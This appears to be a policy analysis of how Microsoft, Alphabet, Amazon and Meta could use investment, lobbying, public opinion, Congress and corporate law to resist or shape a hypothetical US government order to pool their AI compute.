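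The companies' leverage through their staff may also shrink. jhallard points out that labs are automating as much of their research as they can, and thinks a lab with fifteen executives and a lot of software would be much easier to coerce than one that needed 200 particular researchers. A patient government might wait for that to happen. Staff could also become less essential in data centres, where software already handles most breakdowns.

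### The power that comes from investing

If the government needs the companies to keep building data centres, they have some influence over it even when they ask for nothing. Political scientists call this structural power, the influence a company has because the economy depends on its investment. Instrumental power comes from deliberate political action such as lobbying, donations and personal access.

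In the classic account, *Politics and Markets* (1977), Charles Lindblom argued that private firms in a market economy decide what gets built and how many people have jobs, and that voters blame the government when those decisions turn out badly. A government can forbid a company to do something, but it can't easily command it to invest, so it has to offer inducements. In *The Market as Prison* (1982), he added that when managers expect lower returns, they invest less, people lose their jobs, and the politicians responsible are blamed, without anyone having planned to punish them.

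Later work suggested that this power was less automatic. Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein showed in a 1988 model that a government could in principle tax shareholders heavily without reducing investment, if it taxed the profits they consumed and spared what they reinvested. In their model, however, firms that expected the tax cut investment before it took effect. Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson argued in 2002 that structural power varies over time and with how easily firms can move elsewhere.

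Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke compared the bank bailouts of 2008 and found that a bank's ability to refuse government capital depended mostly on whether it could do without that country's market. HSBC earned most of its money outside Britain, so it could refuse the British government's capital. Large American banks that did not want public money took it anyway, because their future income depended on the American market and they could not defy its regulators. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta are in a similar position to those American banks, because they sell all over the world but could hardly give up the United States.

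Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen later described another source of strength, which banks mostly lack. People use companies like Amazon every day and may resent politicians who interfere with the service. In the half-fleet example, this would give Google an advantage over a company like Oracle, whose AI chips mostly serve other businesses.

The four companies now invest on a scale that few governments could ignore. By Fitzgerald's count, they spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion over the whole year, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion, a total of $720–740 billion. Fitzgerald thinks the total will probably reach a trillion dollars in 2027.

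Business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data centre buildings came to 2.5 per cent of US GDP in the third quarter of 2026, about double its average from 2009 to 2024, according to Klein. That figure includes office laptops and phone networks. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) estimates that the AI part alone was about 0.8 per cent in the first quarter. The companies' capital expenditure is larger than either figure might suggest, because some of it pays for warehouses or for data centres abroad. Many of the chips are also imported, so buying them adds little to US output.

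AI spending matters more to growth than to the size of the economy, because it has risen so quickly. Pringle's *Hyperscalers have got a huge PR problem with data centers* (2026) reports Goldman Sachs's finding that AI spending supplied almost a percentage point of real US growth in the first half of 2025, and that growth would nearly have stopped without it. The forecasting firm Pantheon Macroeconomics concluded that total business investment would have shrunk in the fourth quarter of 2025 without AI infrastructure (reported in Edwards, 2026). The economy may come to depend on this spending even more. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) describes a Brookings paper in which AI infrastructure averages 3.63 per cent of GDP through 2032.

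Share prices matter as well, since tens of millions of Americans own these companies through pension and index funds. The four made up a little under a fifth of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, at the end of 2025. Together with Oracle and SpaceX, they were worth about $13.6 trillion in early November 2026, according to Klein. Alphabet lost almost 13 per cent of its market value, or $500 billion, in one day in October after a disappointing quarter. If a pooling order caused the same percentage fall in all four, the S&P 500 would drop by more than 2 per cent, even without any fall in Nvidia or in the firms that build and power the data centres.

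### Would the companies stop building?

The most aggressive use of this power would be an investment strike, in which the companies stopped building data centres until the government withdrew its order. This would be very hard to carry out. The companies can't move the data centres they already have. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, and another $152 billion of obligations that included leases yet to begin, so it would have to break contracts or pay for things it didn't use. If only one company stopped building, its customers would go to the others.

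Chips are scarce, which makes a strike even less attractive. If Microsoft cancelled its orders with Nvidia, both Meta and the national project would gladly take them, so the strike could give the government the chips that Microsoft was trying to keep from it.

A fall in investment that nobody organises is more plausible. Take a data centre that costs $100 million and should bring in $130 million in today's money after running costs. If the company thinks the government might take half of that income without paying, the project still makes sense until the chance of this passes 46 per cent. If the expected income is only $110 million, the limit is 18 per cent. An order, or even a serious rumour of one, would therefore stop the least profitable projects first. In line with Przeworski and Wallerstein's point about anticipation, the cuts could begin well before any official signed an order. A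 credible promise to pay the full market price would prevent most of them.

Outside investors might pull back before the companies did. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, meaning their businesses brought in less cash than they spent on new assets. Over the previous twelve months the four companies together had $62 billion of free cash flow, 70 per cent less than a year earlier. The four companies increasingly need outside money. Meta owns only 20 per cent of two data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, expected to cost $41 billion, and is due to start renting them in 2028 and 2029. Investors in the next such project would want a higher return if the government might take control of the building or of Meta's chips.

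A protest would also be hard to tell from an ordinary delay. In October, Microsoft cut its spending forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. There is no reason to doubt that explanation, but a company quietly holding back could offer the same one.

The direct damage to the economy would be noticeable but not crippling. If the four companies cut capital expenditure by a quarter, they would spend about $180 billion less in a year, a little over half a per cent of US GDP. Output would fall by less than that because imports would fall too. A government that thought it was months from superintelligence might well accept that loss. It would worry more about the effect on share prices and borrowing costs.

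### The tariff pause of April 2025

Markets forced President Trump to retreat in April 2025. On 2 April he announced tariffs on almost every country, much higher than investors had expected. The S&P 500 fell by about 12 per cent in four trading days, but he kept the tariffs. Then investors began to sell US government bonds, which they normally buy when shares fall. The yield on ten-year bonds rose from about 4 per cent to 4.5 per cent within days, which made government borrowing more expensive. On 9 April, hours after the highest tariffs took effect, Trump suspended most of them for 90 days. He told reporters that he had been watching the bond market and that people were getting "a little queasy". The S&P 500 rose 9.5 per cent that day.

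Trump gave up less than the stock market rally suggested, because he kept a 10 per cent tariff on most imports and raised the tariffs on China further. Two days later, the administration exempted computers, servers and chips from the new country-by-country tariffs, which spared the companies building data centres a large bill.

A pooling order might not disrupt the bond market as the April 2025 tariffs did. The tariffs hurt importers of every kind and made investors worry about inflation and the reliability of American policy. An order to four companies would hurt their shareholders most. If those shareholders sold technology stocks and bought government bonds, as frightened investors usually do, the government could borrow more cheaply. The fall in share prices in April 2025 was not enough by itself to change Trump's mind. The companies would have a better chance of resisting the order if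 investors concluded that no large business in America was safe and sold government bonds as well.

Some investors also concluded from that week that Trump would back down from any threat that upset the markets, and by May 2025 they were openly betting on it. If investors expected him to abandon a pooling order too, they would sell less, which would put less pressure on him to do so.

Governments also accept much larger losses when they are frightened enough. The S&P 500 fell by about a third in February and March 2020, and the pandemic shutdowns went ahead anyway. A president who saw advanced AI as that kind of emergency could prepare for a market fall, for example by publishing the payment terms along with the order. A fall would be most likely to save the companies if the order came as a surprise and included no compensation terms.

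## Lobbying, campaign money and public opinion

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta would have some influence in Washington even if they never spoke to a politician, because they own the data centres and pay for new ones. They also try to influence politicians directly, through lobbying, donations and personal access. Some of this effort is easy to measure, because US law requires companies to report their federal lobbying spending every quarter.

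### What the four companies spend on lobbying

| Company | 2025 | 2026 (period covered) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | about $19 million (January–September) |
| Amazon | $17.7 million | $4.4 million (January–March) |
| Alphabet | $16.6 million | about $9.4 million (January–June) |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | about $5 million (January–June) |

Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* gives the 2025 figures for Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft. Issue One is a bipartisan group that wants to reduce the influence of money in politics. Amazon gives its own figure in its *2025 U.S. Political Engagement Policy and Statement* (2025).

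Meta's 2026 total combines $7.1 million in the first quarter (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026), nearly $6 million in the second (Issue One, *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day*, 2026) and $5.9 million in the third (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). Amazon's first-quarter figure is also from Axios. Amazon spent $4.6 million in the last quarter of 2025 (Axios, *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again*, 2026), so it had probably spent about $13 million by the end of September 2026. Microsoft's figure comes from the Financial Times, as reported in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

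Estimates of Alphabet's lobbying spending differ, probably because the company files some of its reports through subsidiaries. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which cites Bloomberg, gives only $13.1 million for 2025. Fortune (2026) includes all the subsidiaries and gives $4.13 million for the first quarter of 2026, while Axios gives $2.9 million for Google. The table uses the count that includes subsidiaries.

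Together the four companies spent about $71 million on federal lobbying in 2025. That is 1.3 per cent of the $5.33 billion that all organisations reported, according to LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*. It is also less than one hour of the four companies' capital expenditure at their 2026 rate. They could spend ten times as much on lobbying without visibly affecting their accounts, so a shortage of money would not stop them from fighting a pooling order.

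Much of this lobbying has nothing to do with AI. In the second quarter of 2025, Meta's subjects included misinformation, digital trade and children's safety online, and Amazon's included music licensing and telehealth, according to Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending* (2025). The lobbying reports give total spending and a list of subjects, but not the amount spent on each. Meta spends the most of the four on lobbying but owns the least compute, so these totals don't reliably show how hard each company would fight to keep its chips.

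The reports also leave out personal access. All four companies gave to Trump's inauguration fund in 2025, and all four were on the White House's list of donors to its new ballroom. In 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, joined a White House advisory council on AI. Issue One says the White House intervened so that Zuckerberg and Alphabet's Sundar Pichai would not have to testify at a Senate hearing planned for July. Alphabet paid for 111 federal lobbyists that spring and Meta paid for 86. But a pooling order would come from the president, so a chief executive who can call him might achieve more than all of those lobbyists.

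### Trade associations and election money

Amazon's statement lists several hundred groups that each received at least $10,000 from its public policy office in 2025. They include the US Chamber of Commerce, the Business Roundtable, the Data Center Coalition, the AI Infrastructure Coalition, and the technology associations TechNet and NetChoice. The list also includes research institutes of nearly every political leaning, from the Cato Institute to the Center for American Progress. One of them is the R Street Institute, whose Adam Thierer argues against government control of AI. R Street favours free markets anyway, and the payment doesn't show that Amazon bought his opinion. Through these payments, Amazon already has ties to many of the people journalists would ask about a pooling order.

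The technology associations spend little on federal lobbying. TechNet reported $440,000 in the second quarter of 2026 and NetChoice $60,000. The Chamber of Commerce spends much more, with $1.4 billion of reported lobbying since 2007, and could be more useful to the companies. It could argue that a president who can take over Amazon's servers might also take over the property of manufacturers and oil companies, and it could do so without seeming to speak only for the technology industry.

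American companies may not donate directly to candidates for Congress, but they may give unlimited amounts to a super PAC, a committee that spends on elections without coordinating with the candidates. The best-known AI super PAC of the 2026 midterms was Leading the Future. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) lists its major donors as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. None of the four companies is among them.

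Meta set up its own super PACs in 2025, the American Technology Excellence Project and a committee for California. By February 2026, it reportedly planned to spend $65 million on state elections. State legislatures were writing most of the AI laws that Meta disliked.

Amazon says it made no federal campaign contributions in 2025 and no independent expenditures, federal or state. It gave $375,000 each to the Democratic and Republican governors' associations and $50,000 to Georgia Digital Infrastructure PAC. It also spent $9.66 million on state and local government relations, more than half of what it spent on federal lobbying. These sums make sense for a company that needs permits and electricity in states run by both parties. They would help less against a federal order, although a friendly governor could object to it.

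Leading the Future and its affiliates spent millions of dollars on races from South Carolina to Arizona, and Ruddock judges that the industry's super PACs gained little from it. One affiliate, Build American AI, concentrated on Ohio. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that voters there elected Sherrod Brown to the Senate after he called his opponent "the face of data centers". The super PACs might have done better in a year when fewer people were angry about electricity bills.

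### One bill, one defeat and one victory

The clearest test of what the companies can get from Congress is the 2025 budget bill, officially the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Congress kept the bill's large tax break for companies that buy equipment but dropped a ban on state AI laws that was originally in it.

The ban would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI rules for ten years. Minkin, in *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes*, says Big Tech backed it heavily. It passed the House in May 2025 as part of a bill of about a thousand pages. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the bill and later said she hadn't known the ban was in it. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had objected to the ban before the House vote, and seventeen Republican governors opposed it afterwards. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. The opposition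 was weaker than that margin suggests, because even Ted Cruz, the ban's main sponsor in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

The companies' allies tried again that autumn, with the annual defence bill, and failed again. In December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from them. A president can challenge state laws in court but can't cancel them by decree, so Issue One overstates the order's effect when it calls it a moratorium on AI regulation and one of the industry's biggest wins of the year. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a law that would override state AI laws. Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were all still pushing for one that spring, according to *653 million in campaign contributions, armies of lobbyists*, by the campaign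 group Tech Oversight. By then the companies had lobbied for about a year and won the president's support, but Congress had not passed the law they wanted.

The tax break lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment, including servers, in the year they start using it. An earlier version was being phased out. Under the old schedule, a company that installed $100 million of servers in 2026 could have deducted $36 million in the first year, saving $7.6 million at the 21 per cent corporate tax rate. Under the 2025 law, it deducts the whole $100 million and saves $21 million. It then has nothing left to deduct in later years, so the benefit is mostly that it keeps the extra $13.4 million for longer, like an interest-free loan. On $100 billion of servers, the loan would be more than $13 billion.

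Amazon reported paying one firm $240,000 to lobby on corporate tax, including this bill, according to Congress.wiki. But the tax break would probably have passed even if Amazon had never hired the firm, because it also helps factories, airlines and farms, and Republicans had wanted to make it permanent since 2017.

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, examined 98 policy disputes in Washington and found that the side with more money won only slightly more often than chance would predict. The side defending the status quo had a much bigger advantage, because most proposals for change failed. In the dispute over state AI laws, the companies wanted change. If a pooling plan needed a new law, they would be defending the status quo, which should be easier. A president who used the Defense Production Act could avoid that obstacle by acting first and leaving Congress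 to undo the order if it could.

### Why business wins when few people are watching

Pepper Culpepper gives a different explanation in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), which compares how several European countries and Japan decided who could take over companies. Managers care a great deal about the rules on hostile takeovers, but most voters hardly think about them. Culpepper found that managers usually got the rules they wanted on such subjects, through what he calls quiet politics. Politicians had little to gain from learning the details, journalists relied on business for information, and officials often left the drafting to committees full of company representatives.

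Executive pay is no more complicated than takeover law, but voters get angry about it. That anger gives politicians a reason to learn the subject and to be seen opposing the companies, which makes the companies' expertise and access less useful. Business can still win, but it needs support from parties or the public. In Culpepper's account, the number of voters who care about an issue, which he calls salience, therefore matters more than how much business spends.

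The 2025 bill fits this account fairly well. Almost nobody cares about depreciation schedules, and that part of the bill became law with little public argument. The ban on state AI laws passed the House before many voters noticed it, then failed when governors and parents' groups began to campaign against it. But one bill can't prove the theory. The ban also lacked the support of most Republican governors, while nearly all Republicans wanted the tax break.

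An issue that has drawn little public attention can also become prominent. For years, states gave data centres generous tax exemptions. Ruddock cites an estimate that the Texas exemption is approaching a projected $3.3 billion, and by 2026 candidates were campaigning to abolish it.

### The ballot measures of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, almost all the US towns and counties that voted on whether to restrict data centres chose to do so. CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the restrictive side won 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. An Axios report, *Tech giants turn to cash, concessions for AI rebrand* (Curi, 2026), gives the tally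 as 43–1.

The Axios and CNBC counts both have ten states and one industry win, and differ only by three restrictive results. Curi doesn't list the measures, but the difference may be three recall votes held the same day in Piqua, Ohio, where voters removed their mayor and two city commissioners for supporting a $1 billion Meta data centre. If Axios counted those votes and CNBC didn't, the totals match exactly. The two may also have treated advisory questions differently. Ruddock writes of thirteen states, perhaps because she includes measures from earlier in the year.

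Ohio had 21 of the 41. Some of its towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and others, including Piqua, banned all data centres. Across the country, an average of 75 per cent of voters favoured the restrictions, according to Curi.

The near-unanimous result overstates how much Americans dislike data centres, because measures like these reach the ballot mostly in places where opponents have organised. An NBC exit poll is better evidence. It found that 76 per cent of voters would oppose a new data centre in their own community, and that 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The first figure could reflect ordinary reluctance to live next to any large industrial building, but the second is hard to explain by that reluctance.

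The companies began offering concessions before the vote and offered more after it. Amazon has allocated $1 billion over five years to communities with data centres. That averages $200 million a year, about 0.1 per cent of its current annual investment. Microsoft has a "Datacenter Community Pledge". In many of its proposals, the industry commits to paying for the power and infrastructure that data centres need, so that other customers' bills don't rise. Curi expects more payments like the $50,000 bonuses that teachers in Louisiana received after Meta built there. Senator Elizabeth Warren reported in October that major technology companies still weren't covering the full infrastructure costs and were still seeking tax breaks.

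These concessions cost the companies little and leave them in control of their machines. They suggest that the companies respond to public anger mainly by paying people and promising to behave better. The companies might well try the same approach first with a pooling order, by offering the government discounted compute.

Local restrictions on data centres could make pooling more attractive to a government. Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to impose them have about 45 per cent of planned US capacity, according to Stanciuc. If new sites take longer to build, existing ones become more valuable, and a government in a hurry has more reason to take over data centres that are already running. It could instead build on a military base, where local zoning rules generally don't apply, but it would still need a great deal of electricity.

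The companies want the federal government's help against the states on data centres and AI laws, which makes it awkward for them to oppose the White House.

### Would a pooling order be quiet?

For a small order, the government might attach a priority rating to an ordinary cloud contract, classify the details and ask for 50,000 H100-equivalents. Few voters would hear about it or understand the technical terms. Officials would need the companies to tell them which chips they could spare and when, so the companies would help write the terms. Culpepper's argument suggests they would win favorable ones, perhaps including a good price, exemptions for their own labs and a slow timetable. They would probably weaken the order rather than stop it.

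Secrecy would also make it harder for the companies to resist an order. If they couldn't discuss it, they couldn't ask their customers or shareholders to object, and they would have trouble finding allies in Congress outside the few committees with access to classified matters.

An order for half of the companies' chips could not stay secret for long. Customers would lose services, investors would demand an explanation, and the opposition party would ask who had authorised it. Most voters already considered AI an important issue in November 2026, so journalists would not need to convince them that the story mattered.

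It is much less clear which side the public would take. A president could present pooling as a way to make very rich companies serve the country, and many people would probably approve. Roughly 80 per cent of Americans support rules for AI safety and data security even if they slow development, according to Issue One. Republican politicians have also learned that defending data centres can hurt them with voters. In September the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres, but he still lost in November to a Democrat who blamed him for the building boom.

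People who distrust technology companies don't necessarily trust the government more. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 59 per cent of American adults had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 per cent had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. The survey didn't ask about the government owning or running AI systems, which might well frighten people more than poor regulation.

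In Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, residents have been fighting a data centre planned by the University of Michigan and the federal Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ruddock reports that Michigan's new senator, Abdul El-Sayed, supported a local moratorium. The residents' objections evidently don't depend on private ownership. Pooling wouldn't satisfy voters like these, because the data centres would use just as much power and water under federal control.

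The companies would have a better chance with the public if they talked about the government's new power and said little about their own losses. Few voters would be upset that Alphabet had to delay its next model. More might worry about a president who controlled both the most capable AI and the servers that hold their email, and both left-wing critics of Trump and conservative critics of big government could raise that concern without defending Alphabet. This argument works best against a complete takeover. It would probably alarm fewer people if officials took only AI chips, promised not to touch anyone's data and paid a fair price.

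Voters might also accept an order they would have rejected a month earlier if an AI system had just caused a serious disaster or China seemed about to pull far ahead. The companies have no obvious way to prepare for such a shift in opinion with lobbying or campaign donations.

### What changes in Congress

The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and Democrats are poised to take over powerful committees, according to Curi. Many of the winners, including Brown in Ohio and James Talarico, who won a Senate seat in Texas, campaigned against the spread of data centres. Senator Ed Markey predicts that technology executives will have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". The companies are now less likely to get the federal override of state AI laws that they want, and they can expect more hearings about electricity prices.

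The same Democrats might still help the companies oppose a pooling order. Those who think Alphabet has too much power over AI may be even less willing to give that power to Trump. Republicans who dislike nationalisation could join them, which would give the companies a majority whose members disagree on most other issues.

Even a large majority in Congress might not be able to stop the order, because the president could veto a law against it and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. Congress's control of spending is more useful to the companies. Renting half of their chips would cost tens of billions of dollars a year at market prices, and a House opposed to the order could refuse the money. That could delay the project or encourage the president to take the chips first and argue about payment later.

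Congress could also act through the Defense Production Act itself. The renewal bill would limit priority orders to declared emergencies, but it expires if it hasn't passed by 3 January, and the new committees would then have to start again. Warren is the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, which handles the act, and would be in line to chair the committee under a Democratic majority. She has little sympathy for the companies, but she may object even more to giving this president a free hand. The scope of the act's priority powers is too technical for most voters to follow, so the companies' lobbyists would have a better chance of shaping it than of winning a public fight after a president had already used those powers.

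## What directors owe shareholders, and who controls the votes

Directors owe the company and its shareholders fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act loyally and with care. These duties seldom require directors to refuse to pool compute, and they never permit them to disobey a valid order. A company that failed to stop a pooling plan in Congress could still argue that its directors work for the shareholders and so can't lawfully give away its compute, but this is mostly wrong. The duties do give directors good reasons to ask for a fair price and to think before they sign.

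### What the duties require

The law of the state where a company is incorporated sets its directors' duties, even if the company has its offices elsewhere. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington. Amazon moved its incorporation from Washington to Delaware in 1996, and Alphabet has been incorporated in Delaware since Google created it in 2015. In early 2025 Meta discussed leaving Delaware, perhaps for Texas, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in TBPN Digest (2025). But in April 2026 it was still telling shareholders that Delaware law governed its directors' liability (Meta, 2026).

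A move to Texas would make Meta's directors harder to sue. Under a 2025 Texas law, a listed company can bar shareholders who own less than 3 per cent of it from suing on its behalf. Three per cent of Meta is worth more than $30 billion, so very few investors would qualify. Washington State's rules for directors are close to Delaware's, and its courts often look to Delaware cases, so the Delaware rules are a fair guide to all four companies.

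The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found the directors of a railcar company grossly negligent for agreeing to sell it after a two-hour meeting, without reading the contract. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith and put the company's interests ahead of their own.

Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors were informed, honest and free of personal conflicts, and don't assess whether their decision was wise. A shareholder who challenges the directors has to rebut that presumption. Even a shareholder who proves carelessness may collect nothing, because most large companies' charters excuse directors from paying damages for it. Meta's charter has such a clause, and the company warns investors that it may discourage them from suing. Delaware law doesn't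 let a charter excuse directors from damages for disloyalty or knowing violations of the law.

Directors also have a duty of oversight, which dates from the *Caremark* case of 1996. They must try honestly to set up a system that detects lawbreaking inside the company, and not ignore its warnings. Shareholders rarely win these cases, but they sometimes get a settlement. Google agreed in 2025 to spend $500 million over ten years on compliance, after shareholders sued over its antitrust violations. That October the board created a Risk and Compliance Committee, according to Alphabet (2026). If the government ordered Alphabet to supply compute, that committee would presumably have to check whether the data centres were supplying it. Directors who knew that staff were deliberately slowing repairs and did nothing would be taking a personal legal risk.

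Directors face a stricter duty when they sell control of the company. Since *Revlon* (1986), they have had to seek the best price reasonably available, because shareholders won't get another chance to be paid for control. An order to pool chips wouldn't trigger this duty, however many chips it covered, because Amazon's shareholders, for example, would still own the company.

### Why an order differs from a request

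Directors can't break the law to make money. In a 2011 case about a coal company with a record of safety violations, a Delaware judge said that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." The board therefore doesn't have to show that obeying a valid order will be profitable. It can challenge the order in court, but whether to do so is a business judgment, so a shareholder who sued the board for not fighting harder would have little chance of winning.

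If the government asks for compute rather than ordering it, the board needs a reason to agree, though the reason can be modest. Delaware's corporation statute allows companies to donate to the public welfare, to give aid in wartime or another national emergency, and to do business that the board finds to be "in aid of governmental authority". Directors may also count future contracts or the government's goodwill as a return. But courts expect a gift to be reasonable in size. In 1969 Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears most of the state's company cases, upheld a gift of about $528,000 in stock to a charity and used the federal limit on tax-deductible donations as a guide to what was reasonable.

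The DPA also protects those who comply with an order. Under section 707, nobody is liable for damages or penalties for anything "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. If Amazon took chips from Anthropic to fill an order that looked valid, Anthropic couldn't collect damages for the broken contract, and Amazon's shareholders couldn't collect damages from the directors for complying. A board therefore can't easily justify a refusal on the grounds that the order might be illegal. Congress made this section permanent, so it stays in force when most of the act lapses.

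The protection covers only what the order requires. If officials demanded 50,000 H100-equivalents and Amazon cut off customers who were renting 200,000, those customers could still sue over the other 150,000. Section 707 also doesn't bar injunctions, and a foreign court hearing a foreign customer's claim wouldn't have to apply it. The government doesn't promise to repay a company that loses anyway. Companies that had made the herbicide Agent Orange under priority orders asked to be reimbursed for their settlement with Vietnam veterans. The Supreme Court refused in *Hercules v. United States* (1996), saying that the act "plainly provides immunity, not indemnity".

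It is less clear how much pressure counts as an order. In 1976 a federal appeals court let the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas rely on the act to excuse late deliveries to Eastern Air Lines, although the Pentagon had mostly pressed it informally to put military work first. After workers at its meat plants died of covid, Tyson Foods argued that it had kept the plants open under federal direction, but appeals courts found that the government had encouraged it to stay open, not ordered it to. The Tyson rulings were about which court should hear the cases, so they don't settle how far section 707 reaches. Still, a lawyer who had read them would tell a board to get the order in writing. A company that refuses a request may be willing to cooperate but want the government to order it to first.

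### An order to reserve capacity at a fair price

Suppose a valid order required Microsoft to reserve 30 per cent of the AI compute it owned at the end of 2025, about a million H100-equivalents, and the government paid Microsoft's normal prices. At $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, that would come to roughly $18 billion a year.

Microsoft's shareholders would not vote on this, because boards and managers decide whom a company sells to, whatever the size of the contract. Customers who lost capacity might sue, but section 707 would probably defeat their claims for damages. A shareholder could bring a derivative suit, which is a suit against the directors on the company's behalf, with any damages going to the company. But it is hard to see what the directors would have done wrong. The rules for priority orders let a company turn down a buyer who won't meet its regular prices and terms, so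 the directors could show that they had protected the price.

Investors would have a better claim if Microsoft hid the order's consequences. If it kept forecasting fast growth in its cloud business while knowing that 30 per cent of its AI chips were no longer for sale to anyone else, investors who relied on the forecast when buying shares could sue for securities fraud. The order wouldn't excuse a misleading forecast unless it also required secrecy, and perhaps not even then.

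### A voluntary transfer below cost

Suppose the government only asks, rather than orders. Amazon agrees to let the project use 100,000 H100-equivalents for a year, and charges $1 an hour less for each than it costs to run. Amazon would lose $876 million, about 0.4 per cent of what it planned to invest in 2026.

Here too, shareholders have no vote, but any of them could bring a derivative suit. Under Delaware law the shareholder must first ask the board to sue, or show that asking would be useless because too many directors have conflicts or face a serious risk of liability. Many suits fail at this stage. If the case got further, Amazon's directors could say they expected more federal cloud work or wanted to avoid a compulsory order on worse terms. They would very probably win, because the shareholder would have to prove waste, meaning a deal so one-sided that no sensible business person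 would have accepted it.

If Amazon gave away half of its AI compute, it would lose the use of 1.25 million H100-equivalents, which could bring in about $22 billion a year at $2 an hour each. Vague hopes of goodwill would hardly justify that loss. Shareholders would have a serious case, though the directors could still defend themselves if they had good evidence that the government would otherwise have taken more.

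The directors would also be easier to sue if they got something for themselves, such as the committee seats that executives receive for cooperating in *AI 2027*. A shareholder could argue that the executives had traded the company's property for personal power. If a judge agreed that most of the board had a conflict of interest, the business judgment rule would no longer protect the directors, and they would have to prove that both the price and the process were fair.

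### A merger of Google DeepMind into a joint lab

Alphabet's shareholders would probably not get a vote if the company put Google DeepMind, including its staff and models, into a joint laboratory with other companies. Shareholders vote when their own company merges or sells "all or substantially all" of its assets. Alphabet itself would not be merging, and Delaware courts read "substantially all" strictly. In 2004 the Court of Chancery let the newspaper group Hollinger International sell the Telegraph papers without a vote, although they were roughly half of the business.

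Shareholders could reasonably reply that Google DeepMind matters far more than the revenue it brings in, because search, advertising and the cloud business all use its models. But Alphabet would still own the world's most used search engine and about 5 million H100-equivalents, so a court would probably not require a vote. The sale-of-control duties wouldn't apply either, because nobody would have taken control of Alphabet.

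A shareholder who wanted to stop the merger would have to sue quickly, because no judge could undo the sharing of knowledge once researchers from several companies had spent a few weeks explaining their methods to each other. If Alphabet received shares in the joint lab at an independent valuation and kept the right to use its models, Alphabet's directors would probably win. If it received nothing, its shareholders would have a much stronger case than Amazon's shareholders would have over providing compute cheaply for a year, because Alphabet would be giving up something it could never rebuild in the same form.

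### Whom the government would have to persuade

| Company | Legal home | Who holds the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Delaware | Mark Zuckerberg, about 61 per cent |
| Alphabet | Delaware | Larry Page, 27.4 per cent; Sergey Brin, 25.3 per cent |
| Amazon | Delaware | Widely spread; Jeff Bezos has under a tenth |
| Microsoft | Washington | Widely spread; no individual has more than a few per cent |

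Some shares at Meta and Alphabet carry ten votes each, and the founders own most of them. Zuckerberg has 61 per cent of Meta's votes but only about 13 per cent of its shares, according to PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder resolution listed on an investor network's website. A shareholder proposal to give every Meta share one vote failed with 25.79 per cent of the vote, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. If Zuckerberg voted all his shares against it, at least about two-thirds of the other votes must have been in favour.

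Page and Brin together held 52.7 per cent of Alphabet's votes in April 2026. Alphabet sold new shares in June to help pay for data centres, but this hardly changed the founders' voting power. After the public sale, shares with ten votes each still carried 58.83 per cent of the vote, according to Alphabet's *Prospectus Supplement* (2026). At that sale's price, Alphabet would have to issue more than $250 billion of ordinary voting shares before Page and Brin lost their joint majority. It could also raise money by selling a third type of share, which normally has no votes.

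At Meta, the government would have to persuade only Zuckerberg, who is chairman, chief executive and controlling shareholder, and could replace any director who disagreed with him. At Alphabet, officials would talk to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, but he has less than 1 per cent of the votes. Page and Brin, the founders, have a majority only when they vote together, so a deal that only one of them supported could be challenged at the next annual meeting. If a merger of Google DeepMind needed a shareholder vote, the two of them could pass it without anyone else's support.

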